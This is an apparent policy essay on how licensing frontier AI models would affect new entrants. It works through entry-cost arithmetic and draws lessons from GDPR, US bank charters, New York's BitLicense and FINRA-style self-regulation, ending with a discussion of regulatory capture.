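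Both scores can be right because usage counts cheap and expensive requests equally. Spending is the better guide for an entrant trying to recover the cost of a frontier model. The order of the companies also changes under other measures. Of 162 businesses that named a main platform for building AI agents, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

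Even in a concentrated market, the leader can be overtaken. OpenAI led in 2023, and Vipra and Korinek thought first movers would have a large advantage if they kept investing. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025 and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. Anthropic was no longer a new company by then, but its rise shows that customers will switch. A license that prevented the next challenger from releasing a model would remove a kind of competition that still works.

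In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four possible futures for the structure of the market, depending on how much capital it takes to build a competitive model and how interchangeable models become. If each generation of models needs more capital than the last, that requirement will keep out nearly everyone a license could have kept out. If capable models become cheap to build, the license could become the largest remaining barrier. A license that does little harm to competition today may therefore do more later.

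### The entry condition

A company deciding whether to build a model that needs a license before release can compare what it expects to earn with what it must spend first. It should enter if

p × V × (1 − D/W) > S + F

where:

- V is the operating profit it expects if it can release the model immediately, before subtracting the cost of development;
- S is the cost of development;
- F is the cost of getting the license, including tests, lawyers and fees;
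- p is the chance of approval;
- D is the delay the license causes;
- W is the earning period, the time between the planned release and the point when competitors' models take away the profit.

Without a licensing requirement, F and D are zero and p is 1, so the condition becomes V > S. A company that fails this simpler test would stay out anyway, so its absence is not an effect of licensing.

The formula assumes that the company spends S and F before it learns the decision, that profit arrives evenly over the earning period, and that a refused model earns nothing. The last assumption overstates the loss from a refusal if the company can fix the model and apply again, or sell it abroad. Assuming even profit probably understates the loss from delay, because a new model may earn most in its first weeks. The formula also leaves out the costs of waiting, such as rent during the review on chips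 meant to serve customers, unless the company can use them for something else.

### Two worked cases

These figures are illustrative. The first company spends $1,000 million on development and expects an operating profit of $1,500 million. The second spends $50 million and expects the same rate of return. Both pay $20 million for the license, lose a sixth of the earning period and have a 90 percent chance of approval.

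| $ million | Large entrant | Small entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit with immediate release | 1,500 | 75 |
| Development cost | 1,000 | 50 |
| Margin without a license | 500 | 25 |
| License cost | −20 | −20 |
| Delay of one-sixth of the earning period | −250 | −12.5 |
| 10 percent risk of refusal | −125 | −6.25 |
| Margin with a license | 105 | −13.75 |

The large entrant still goes ahead, but the license reduces its margin by almost four-fifths. The budgeted $20 million is the smallest part of the loss. Delay costs more than twelve times as much, and the risk of refusal more than six times as much. (Applying the risk before the delay would shift $25 million of the loss from delay to risk without changing the total.) A government that counted only fees and legal bills would miss about 95 percent of the burden.

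The license cost reduces the small entrant's margin from $25 million to $5 million. The delay then costs it another $12.5 million, so it stays out. If the government paid the $20 million license cost, the small company would enter with a margin of $6.25 million, despite the same delay and risk. Delay and risk reduce both companies' profits by the same proportion, but the fixed license cost takes 4 percent of the large company's margin and 80 percent of the small one's.

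The large entrant isn't very safe either. With the other figures unchanged, it stays out if the delay exceeds about 24 percent of the earning period or if the chance of approval falls below about 82 percent. Its investors would have to believe that a new agency, with few past decisions to judge it by, will approve at least five out of six applications like theirs.

The result also depends on when the authority decides. If it decided before the company paid for development, it would have no model to test, but a refusal would cost the company only the application. With the same delay, the large entrant's margin would rise from $105 million to $205 million. The small entrant would still lose money, because 90 percent of its remaining $12.5 million doesn't cover a $20 million application.

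A fixed license cost grows relative to the cost of development as development gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1,000 million to develop today would cost about $28 million in two years, and a $20 million license would go from 2 percent of the development cost to 72 percent. Whether a company would still need the license by then depends on what triggers the requirement. The capability would also be worth less to customers by then, so some companies might not enter even if no license were required.

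### What the license itself might cost

Published estimates of the cost of AI rules often cover requirements much less extensive than a frontier license. In a study for the European Commission's assessment of its proposed AI Act, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The estimate applies to companies selling high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants. A frontier developer would also have to test for dangerous capabilities, pay outside evaluators and protect the model from theft, so the European figure is best treated as a minimum.

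Salaries give another rough guide to the cost. Sevilla and colleagues use an average base salary of $310,000 at OpenAI, plus about 40 percent for benefits. At that rate, a team of 20 people preparing applications and running tests would cost almost $9 million a year, or nearly $40 million if each person also received $1.5 million in stock. The $20 million in the worked cases falls within that range. Security could easily cost more than the team, particularly if the authority expects the company to guard against theft by a foreign government.

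Developers would do some of this work without a license, such as publishing a safety framework under California law or testing their models voluntarily, so its cost shouldn't be attributed to the license. Incumbents already do much of this work, so the same requirement may add very little to their costs and a great deal to an entrant's. Even the full $20 million would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's reported annualized revenue.

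The cost also depends on how often a company has to apply. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four months. A company that had to license a new flagship every four months would pay three times a year, and so would its competitors. A license for the whole company could spread that cost over many models.

### How much a delay costs

Dean Ball made the best-known argument about delay in June 2026, while the US government was restricting access to two of Anthropic's models. In *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, quoted in Willison (2026), Ball argues that frontier models are enormously expensive to train and that developers recover a significant fraction of that cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. Ball writes that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which the investment can pay off.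 Ball has announced a move to OpenAI to build a frontier-policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and OpenAI would benefit from shorter reviews.

The estimates for GPT-5 support the claim that the earning period is short. Sevilla and colleagues calculate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue during the model's four months as flagship and spent about $4 billion on compute to serve customers, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. A Google model had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The worked cases assume a delay of one-sixth of the earning period, which is about three weeks if that period is four months. The government's restrictions on the Anthropic models lasted almost that long, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended access for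 all users a day after the order, although the order covered only people who were not US nationals.

But the GPT-5 figures also weaken the argument. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release, more than twice the gross profit that followed, so GPT-5 would have failed the entry condition even without a license requirement. Either some of that research was for later models, or OpenAI's investors were paying for something other than four months of profit. Sevilla and colleagues think both are plausible. A model that loses money can still attract customers, help the company raise capital and provide the research for its successor.

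A short delay matters much less if investors are buying a place in the market for several years. Suppose the large entrant expects to earn its $1,500 million evenly over three years. A three-week delay would cost it about $29 million, compared with $250 million if all the profit comes in four months. The cost for most companies is presumably between these two figures, and closer to the lower one for companies whose customers sign long contracts. Sevilla and colleagues note that business customers are becoming less likely to leave.

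Ball also assumes that the end of the earning period is fixed. If every developer waits three weeks for a license, the competing model that ends the period also arrives three weeks later, so everyone's earning period is as long as before. The company still gets its money later, but that is a much smaller loss. The full cost falls on a company that waits longer than its competitors, or whose competitors don't wait at all. Competitors that may not need the license include foreign companies selling elsewhere and developers of open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months.

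Ball was writing about the incumbents' models, but the argument applies better to entrants. OpenAI's $6 billion included revenue from older models and everything else it sold during those months. An incumbent waiting for a license can keep selling its previous model, so it loses only the extra profit the new one would have brought. An entrant with one model earns nothing until the regulator decides. It is also likely to wait longer, since it has never filed an application and its reviewers have never seen its work. The formula should therefore use a larger D for entrants, even where the statute sets the same deadline for everyone.

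### What fixed costs did to apps and website vendors

The best-studied case of new fixed costs in a digital market is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Companies don't need a license under the GDPR, but they must document how they use personal data and have a valid legal basis for using it, which costs a small company more in proportion to its size.

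In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after GDPR took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced total app use, and the benefit consumers got from apps, by about a third in the long run. Fewer launches harm consumers because nobody knows in advance which apps will be popular, so some of the apps that are never launched would have succeeded.

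This seems like good evidence about the small entrant in the worked cases. An app can cost very little to develop, so a modest compliance cost can exceed the expected profit. The study is much weaker evidence about a company with a billion-dollar budget. It compares the market before and after the law, so other changes to the app store at about the same time could explain some of the fall.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites use for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Smaller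 vendors were therefore excluded partly by their customers' choices. A website that shares responsibility for a vendor's mistakes has a reason to prefer a well-known vendor, regardless of how much a smaller one has spent on compliance.

The same effect could occur with frontier models. A bank may buy from an incumbent, even if an entrant's model is better, because it worries that the entrant will lose its license. But a license could also help entrants, because it gives an unknown company official proof that it passed the same tests as OpenAI. The GDPR offered vendors no such proof at the time, which is one reason not to apply its result directly to licensing. The overall changes in vendor use and concentration had also disappeared by the end of 2018, although they persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. A sudden rise in concentration after a new rule therefore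 doesn't by itself show lock-in.

### When a costly license helps incumbents

A dominant company can benefit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain that rivals with higher costs sell less or charge more, which allows the dominant company to raise its own price. It gains if its price rises by more than its cost per unit. Unlike selling below cost to drive a rival out, this doesn't require the dominant company to lose money first, and the rival doesn't have to leave the market. Salop and Scheffman give mandatory product standards as an example, since a standard can exclude rivals and cost the dominant company nothing.

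A frontier license could benefit an incumbent even though the incumbent must pay for it too. Suppose an incumbent with $40 billion in annual revenue spends $20 million on a license, and an entrant stays out because of the requirement. If competition from the entrant would have forced the incumbent to cut its prices by even 1 percent, the incumbent would have lost $400 million a year, far more than the license cost. Vipra and Korinek include strategic lobbying among the ways incumbents might keep the market closed, and suggest that regulators watch for it.

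The arithmetic shows that incumbents could have a competitive motive for licensing, but not that they are acting on it, because a company that sincerely feared its own models would also ask for licensing. The details of a company's request are more useful evidence. An incumbent mainly trying to raise rivals' costs would favor large fixed requirements, exemptions for models already on sale and long reviews for companies without a record. Anthropic's request for a lower compute threshold, which it expects to affect itself more than most developers, doesn't fit that pattern very well. Its proposal for mandatory outside evaluation fits better, depending on what the evaluators charge.

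Incumbents also compete with one another, so they may not agree on which rule to ask for. A high fixed cost would hurt none of them much, but a slow review would hurt a company that depends on always having the best model more than it would hurt Google, which can keep selling an older model through products people already use.

### Why the first applicant may wait longest

The company at the frontier is usually the first to seek permission to release a new kind of model, which can be a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared how long the US Food and Drug Administration took to approve the first high-risk medical device of each new kind with how long it took to approve similar later devices. The first devices waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least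 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, however, had found that early applicants were approved faster.

The time it took to approve a device had little to do with how new its technology was. Approval times fell substantially once the agency published objective guidelines on what applicants had to show. The first applicant seems to have waited longer because the agency was still working out what to ask for, which later applicants did not have to wait for. Licensing could easily delay the first applicants in frontier AI in the same way, because the tests for these models are still immature.

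This would weaken the incumbents' advantage if they were always the pioneers. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to introduce the first device of a new kind, which fits with the longer wait being hardest on them. An AI start-up that copies an established kind of model could benefit from the leader's review, while one with a new kind of model would itself be the pioneer. The license might then push entrants to imitate the incumbents, even though unusual models are the most likely to displace them.

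The longer wait hurts the leader more when its competitors are close behind. If nobody else can match the model for a year, an extra month of review mostly postpones the profit. But Google needed only about three months to overtake GPT-5. With a lead that short, a leader whose review took a month longer than its follower's would lose about a third of its time in front.

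## What bank and payment licenses did to new entrants

Critics of AI licensing often point to banking, which has required licenses for well over a century. After the 2008 financial crisis, new banks almost stopped opening in the United States. Banking has a much longer record than AI, and economists have spent a decade arguing over how to interpret it. The record supports some of the critics' case, but they usually don't cite the best evidence.

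### The argument from banking to AI

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in technology start-ups, made the argument on a podcast in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen said that big AI companies want "a government-protected cartel", with compliance demands that only a company with "fleets of lawyers" could meet. The example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to stop large banks from endangering the economy. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* adds that more than 1,000 community banks have closed since then, while the biggest banks grew. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

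1. Complicated rules cost a small company more than a large one in proportion to its size.
2. Large companies have the staff to help write the rules, so the rules tend to suit them.
3. After Dodd-Frank, small banks disappeared, few new ones replaced them and the largest grew.
4. A license for frontier AI would be at least as complicated, and incumbents would help write it, so it would have the same effect.

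The blog post *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* argues that the cost of a license is less of a danger than officials using it against people they dislike. It describes how "build your own social network" grew into a demand to build your own card processor and bank too. Microsoft, by contrast, saw bank rules as a model and wanted AI companies to identify their customers as banks do to prevent money laundering, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023).

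Dodd-Frank is an odd example of licensing, because banks needed a license long before 2010. An average of 185 new banks opened each year under that requirement from 1960 to 2006, according to *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026). Many new banks can clearly open under a licensing requirement, so the critics need to show that tougher conditions after the crisis stopped them from opening.

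### How a new bank gets its license

Founders of a bank can apply for a license, called a charter, from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. They also have to apply to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors if a bank fails. An applicant therefore usually needs approval from two authorities.

Capital is a larger obstacle to new banks than the filing fee, which *Where Are All the New Banks* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) puts at a median of $3,000 across states. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer lose anything. The median state minimum was only $1.5 million, but regulators ask for far more in practice. Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) report that $10 million could be enough before the crisis and that regulators have since typically wanted at least $20 million. *How to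 encourage de novo bank formation*, by the community bankers' lobby ICBA, describes a steeper rise, from $7–9 million to $25–30 million.

The founders of BankMiami had to raise $32.5 million. Their chief executive told Congress that they raised most of it quickly, then waited six months before they could finish, according to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* (2026). The bank eventually opened, so counts of companies that the rules kept out don't include it.

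The FDIC also wants a new bank's directors to have worked in banking and to be able to advise the managers from the first day. Applicants must submit a business plan and three years of financial projections, as Gordon Feinblatt's *Maryland Legal Alert for Financial Services* explains. They must then keep to the plan during a probation period, which also brings higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations. The FDIC extended this period from three years to seven in 2009 and returned it to three in 2016. Keeping to a plan for seven years would be unworkable for an AI company, whose flagship model may be replaced after four months.

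An older Banking Exchange article, *Can America grow new banks again*, estimated that starting a bank took a year to 18 months, with no guarantee of approval, and concluded that investors did better to buy an existing one. S&P Global (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve has cited purchases of banks for their charters as a sign of unmet demand for new charters. If licenses are hard to get, existing ones become worth buying, and their owners have a reason to keep new ones scarce.

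### Why new banks stopped opening

An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but Adams and Gramlich counted four in total from 2010 to 2015.

a16z's figure for closures is a poor way to describe this. The number of banks did fall by 836 between 2007 and 2013, but banks were failing and merging at about the usual rate. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, describe a simulation of what would have happened under more typical conditions, in which the number fell by only 269. Missing entrants account for about two-thirds of the decline, both in all banks and in small ones, as McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, had found the year before. This correction helps the critics, since a license mainly affects companies that haven't entered yet.

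Official figures for national charters, from OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), show where the entrants went missing:

| Year | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 138 | 116 |
| 2002 | 32 | 25 |
| 2006 | 57 | 47 |
| 2009 | 22 | 13 |
| 2012 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to August 5 | 22 | 14 |

The OCC refused few applicants in the 2010s because few applied. From 2011 to 2019, it received 15 applications and approved 10. An AI licensing agency's approval rate could likewise make it look harmless even if founders had given up on applying. But the table also shows that applications fell by more than three-quarters between 1998 and 2002, years before the financial crisis or Dodd-Frank, so critics can't blame either for that drop.

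Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to separate the effect of regulation on new bank openings from that of a weak economy. They counted the new banks that opened in each US county each year and estimated how the number depended on local population and income, interest rates and the banking laws in force. Interest rates matter because banks earn money mainly from the gap between the interest they charge borrowers and the interest they pay depositors, and that gap shrinks when rates are near zero. It shrinks most for new banks, which have no older loans still earning higher rates.

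They then used the model to predict entry under two hypothetical conditions. With the economy of 2013 but no regulatory change since the crisis, the predicted number of new banks fell from 136 a year to 34, a drop of 75 percent. With the healthy economy of 2006 plus whatever changed in 2010, it fell from 136 to 9, a drop of 94 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause could deter the same founder. If the weak economy deterred all but a quarter of founders, and the 2010 change deterred all but about 6 percent of those remaining, there would be roughly two new banks a year.

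The study doesn't support attributing the other 25 percent to regulation, because its model has no direct measure of regulation after the crisis. The model only distinguishes the years from 2010 onward from earlier ones, so the 94 percent could reflect Dodd-Frank, the seven-year probation, the unusual effects of near-zero interest rates or fear of another crisis. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anything from none of the decline to 93 percent of it.

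McCord and colleagues object that the model, taken literally, predicts almost no new banks even if the economy recovers fully, so something besides the economy must matter. They also point out that banks' interest income was about as high as in the recovery from the 2001 recession, when many more banks opened. In one survey they cite, the median compliance staff at community banks doubled after Dodd-Frank, though only from one person to two. Adams and Gramlich note, however, that existing banks had also stopped opening branches in new areas, which rules that apply only to new banks can't explain.

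The Federal Reserve's rate rose above 5 percent in 2023, yet only nine new banks received charters that year, which largely contradicts the weak-economy explanation. Jones and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, think technology is the main reason so few banks open. A bank with a good phone app can serve a town without opening a branch there, so the town no longer has room for a new local bank. In their model of the years 1960 to 2023, technology had the largest effect. Substantially cutting both regulation and required capital would add five or six banks a year according to their conclusion, or 13 according to their detailed results, both far below 185.

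Their measures are crude, however. They use spending on information technology across the economy to measure technology, but that spending has risen for sixty years, so it may also reflect other things that changed steadily over the same period. They measure bank regulation by the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, where the government publishes all its rules, not only those for banks. Regulation probably deterred some founders after 2009, but nobody has shown convincingly how many.

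### When regulators became more welcoming

The best evidence for the critics may come from the last two years, because regulators changed their attitude while most of the law stayed the same. Founders and companies filed 31 applications for US bank charters in 2025 up to December 19, nearly four times the previous year's total (Lawson and Mangulabnan, 2025). Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said regulators had signaled for more than a decade that applicants "need not apply" (OCC, 2026). Gould has an obvious interest in blaming his predecessors, but the increase in applications is consistent with his claim.

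Openings have been slower to recover. Four banks opened in 2025. In September 2026, a New Orleans bank became the seventh to open that year, with two more due within months (Reosti, 2026, *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*). Technology and cryptocurrency companies account for much of the rise in applications, and many of them want specialized charters rather than ordinary bank charters. The change of attitude has so far brought back applicants, but not the community banks that a16z had in mind.

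Entry depended heavily on officials' discretion, which is the worrying part for an AI license. Officials could nearly close the market and reopen it without a new statute. An investor backing an AI company for five years would have to consider what the law requires and also guess how the next administration's appointees would treat applications.

### Letting more banks compete

The largest loosening of American bank entry rules concerned branching rather than charters. For most of US history, banks couldn't open branches in other states, and some states restricted branches even within their borders. These rules protected a small-town bank from nearly all competitors except new banks founded in the same town. States began to relax the rules in the 1970s, and Congress removed most of the remaining restrictions in 1994.

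The number of independent banks fell from at least 12,000 in 1980 to under 7,000 in 2000, as stronger banks bought weaker ones. Yet business formation seems to have improved. Black and Strahan (2002) found in *Entrepreneurship and Bank Credit Availability* that more new companies incorporated after states loosened the branching rules, and also as the market share of small banks fell. Strahan (2002) reports in *The Real Effects of U.S. Banking Deregulation* that state economies also grew faster. Lynch (2022) describes an "overwhelming consensus" that this deregulation had good effects. The evidence on new companies is weaker than that consensus suggests, because the effect of branching reform can disappear after correcting for patterns in the statistical errors.

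If the finding holds, customers gained from competition between banks and got more of it as the number of banks fell, so the national number of banks is a poor measure of competition. A town with one protected bank was worse off than a town with branches of three large ones, even though the second case needs fewer banks across the country. Having more lenders nearby may not make loans cheaper, though. Cesare Fracassi of the University of Texas found interest rates 0.07 percentage points higher for every six additional banks in a county, according to *More banks mean higher costs for borrowers* (2026). The likely reason is specific to lending. When many banks bid for a borrower, the winner tends to be the one that most underestimated the risk, so careful banks charge more. I know of no similar reason why having more AI developers would raise prices.

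Britain eased its bank licensing process in 2013. Until then, a new bank had to build its systems, hire staff and raise capital before it knew whether it would get a license, and investors were reluctant to fund all that without one. The reforms reduced the capital a new bank needed at the start. They also let regulators grant a restricted license early, so the bank could accept a very small amount in deposits while it spent up to a year finishing the work.

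British regulators authorized more than two dozen new banks over the following decade, including Monzo and Starling, which customers use mainly through phone apps. The new digital banks still held less than a tenth of personal current accounts in 2021. The staged license was not the only reason new banks entered, since the capital rules changed at the same time and smartphones made a bank without branches practical. Staged licensing also does little for applicants still waiting for the first stage. Revolut applied in 2021 and did not receive its restricted license until July 2024.

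The FDIC adopted its own two-stage process in August 2026. Under its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), an applicant that meets the requirements gets a contingent authorization within 120 days and full approval within the following year. Founders can show investors the contingent authorization before they raise the rest of the money. That addresses the risk of refusal, one of the larger costs in the earlier worked example.

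### New York's license for cryptocurrency companies

The BitLicense, which New York introduced in 2015, is a closer precedent for an AI license than bank charters, which were already old when Dodd-Frank passed. New York imposed it on a young software industry that had developed without a license. It covers companies that hold, transmit or exchange cryptocurrency for customers in the state, but not people who only write and distribute software.

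The application fee is $5,000. A licensee must also have a compliance officer, a cybersecurity program, checks against money laundering, a bond or trust account to protect customers, and whatever capital the state's financial regulator considers sufficient. It needs written approval before it introduces a materially new product. Bitstamp, an exchange, said applying cost about $100,000, including lawyers and staff time. That is small compared with spending on frontier AI, but it was a lot for a company with a few employees, and the license covered only one state.

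Several companies left New York that summer, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. Kraken said the license would cost more than the New York market was worth to it, which is an example of the entry condition in the previous section. Circle got the first license in September 2015, followed by a Ripple subsidiary in 2016 and Coinbase in 2017. Three years after the rule took effect, fewer than ten companies had a BitLicense. Later holders include Robinhood and PayPal, which could easily afford the license.

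New York's BitLicense rule was easier on existing companies than on new ones. A company already doing business in the state could apply within 45 days of the rule taking effect and keep operating unless the regulator refused it. Coinbase, for example, kept its New York customers while it waited. A start-up founded in 2016 had to get a license before it could serve anyone in New York. Legislators writing an AI law would be under pressure to include a similar clause for models already on sale, because few people would want to switch off software that hospitals and banks already use.

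New York's rule set a 90-day deadline, but the count started only when the regulator considered an application complete, and the regulator could extend the deadline. The OCC also counts its 120 days from a complete application. Such deadlines protect entrants much less than they appear to, since an agency can keep delaying the start by asking for more documents.

Counting the companies that left may overstate the harm, because some may have had poor controls, and the license was meant to exclude those. FTX, the exchange that collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars, never had a New York license. But Genesis Global Trading, which did have one, surrendered it in 2024 and paid an $8 million penalty for failures in cybersecurity and money-laundering checks.

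Kraken grew into one of the largest American exchanges without New York. A company that couldn't get a federal AI license couldn't grow in other states instead, so a national license could probably hurt an entrant more than the BitLicense did. New York softened its rule in 2020 by offering conditional licenses to newcomers that worked with an authorized company, and PayPal received the first. Financial technology companies have long reached customers similarly, through partner banks, and Banking Dive describes that dependence as a main reason they now want their own charters. An AI entrant that had to sell its model under an incumbent's license would presumably want its own license too.

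### How far the comparison holds

The capital requirement is probably the biggest obstacle for a new bank, but it has no direct equivalent in AI. Regulators impose it because a bank lends out other people's money and the government insures the deposits, whereas a model developer has no depositors. The bank also keeps the $20 million and can lend or invest it, but an AI company can't do that with money it spends on tests and lawyers. If an AI license required developers to hold reserves or insurance against a catastrophe, the evidence on bank capital would become much more relevant.

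The companies also differ greatly in size. The average new bank in Adams and Gramlich's data had $33 million in assets, so hiring one more compliance officer was a serious expense, but a company trying to match OpenAI would hardly notice it. Banking is therefore a better guide to how a license would affect small AI developers, if the requirement applied to them. However, very few companies could challenge the AI incumbents. The United States could lose a hundred prospective local banks and still have thousands of others, while losing one serious frontier developer might remove a good part of the competition.

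A bank license also gives a new company the benefit of deposit insurance. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000, so most customers have no reason to care how old a bank is. This is presumably part of why companies apply for charters when they could keep using partner banks. An AI license would certify that a model had passed certain tests, but nobody would repay customers if the tests had missed something.

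I doubt the certificate alone would help an unknown developer much. The proposed licenses concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, whereas a hospital choosing a model mostly wants to know whether it gives correct answers and keeps records private. A license that covered accuracy and privacy would reassure customers more, but it would also cost more to get. Approval would be worth more to an entrant if federal contracts depended on it, as under OpenAI's blueprint, but only because companies without it would be excluded.

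Bank licensing discouraged some founders from applying, and this effect carries over to AI more directly than the rest of the banking record because it doesn't depend on deposits or interest rates. Founders stay away if they think officials don't want them, or if they can't tell what officials want. Advisers told Seay and Mangulabnan that applicants still get little insight into what regulators are looking for. A new AI agency's expectations would probably be even harder to work out at first.

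Quincy and Xu (2026), in *Regulation in Crisis*, studied state banking laws between the world wars and found that states raised barriers to entry during the boom of the 1920s and lowered them in the Great Depression. They argue that incumbents' profits had sustained political support for the barriers, and that the barriers came down where bank failures had wiped out those profits. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Dodd-Frank followed a crisis rather than a boom. But it suggests that a legislature shouldn't count on loosening an overly strict AI license later, while license holders are still profiting from it.

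## Choosing who grants the license: the brokerage regulator as a model

Government agencies license American banks, but a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), oversees stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and can expel them, and in practice a firm can't sell securities to the public unless it is a member. The firms fund FINRA through fees, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. A body of this kind is called a self-regulatory organization.

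In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Several competitors praised the idea within a week, and the White House was already considering a version of it. The incumbents would fund the body, so anyone worried about entrenchment has reason to look at it closely, though the other possible grantors have problems too.

### Who pays, who knows and who can be captured

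A legislature could let a government agency grant licenses. It could instead give the job to one industry-funded body under government supervision, or to several government-authorized private evaluators that compete for developers' business.

| | Government agency | Supervised industry body | Competing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees | Member companies | Usually the developer under examination |
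| Who holds the expertise | The agency, if it can hire | Well-paid staff, plus engineers on loan from members | The evaluators, if developers give them access |
| Who is most likely to capture it | Politicians, and companies with influence over them | The largest members | The developers that bring the most business |

An agency would struggle to hire. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI* that the head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its first choice for the job because that person once worked for Anthropic. Rejecting everyone who has worked at a lab excludes some people with divided loyalties, but also many who know how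 to build a frontier model.

Thomas adds that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any federal licensor would be under political control. Entrants would then face the same shifts in official attitude as bank founders do.

An industry body could pay market salaries. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, as Thomas (2026) noted in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. But how members divide the bill matters a great deal to an entrant. If the body employs 200 engineers at $1 million each and a dozen members split the cost equally, each pays about $17 million a year, close to the whole license cost in the earlier worked cases. Thomas would instead charge compute suppliers, which would pass the cost on to their customers. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute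 would pay $40 million, and an entrant that spends $500 million would pay $500,000. The entrant would still need its own staff to prepare for the tests.

In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) favors competing evaluators. One private body might test for cybersecurity risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for each evaluator, and an agency would either make or promptly review any decision to block a release. This arrangement seems good for entrants with unusual models, which a single tester might misjudge. A model built for one purpose could also skip irrelevant tests.

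Evaluators need customers, and Frazier concedes that developers might shop around for the easiest one. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 crisis, by the companies whose bonds they rated. The comparison fits competing evaluators better than it fits FINRA, whose members can't take their fees elsewhere. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers to serve, an evaluator that failed OpenAI's model could lose a large part of its income. Failing an entrant's model would cost it much less and might help it look strict.

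### How a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates

The economic theory of regulatory capture begins with George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to five companies and costs 100 million consumers $2 each. The consumers lose twice as much as the companies gain, but each company has $20 million at stake, while each consumer has too little at stake to fight the rule. Stigler thought control over the entry of new rivals was one of the main things an industry wanted from government.

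Stigler's evidence included state limits on the weight of trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where there were many farmers, who wanted them, and where railroads mostly made long hauls, on which trucks competed poorly. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, extended the theory. He argued that regulators need support from more than one group, so capture is a matter of degree and an industry rarely gets everything it wants.

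A frontier AI regulator could gradually come to favor the incumbents without anyone acting in bad faith. Few other organizations have trained a frontier model, so the regulator would depend on the incumbents for knowledge. This would give them the influence over testing methods that Khan warned about when criticizing OpenAI's blueprint.

Staff movement between testers and labs is a more familiar worry. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to go easy on it, and Thomas would have labs lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules. But the evidence is mixed. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC enforcement lawyers who left for firms defending clients against the SEC had generally been tougher beforehand, perhaps because winning cases advertised their skill. A tester might likewise show skill by finding a dangerous flaw, but a flaw the public never hears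 about wouldn't impress many employers outside the labs.

Funding matters most when funders also have a say over the budget or the board. FINRA's members can't withhold their fees, but an AI body that began as a voluntary club could lose a large share of its money if one member left. Nguyen and colleagues would prevent this with multiyear agreements that tie funding to model access, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either.

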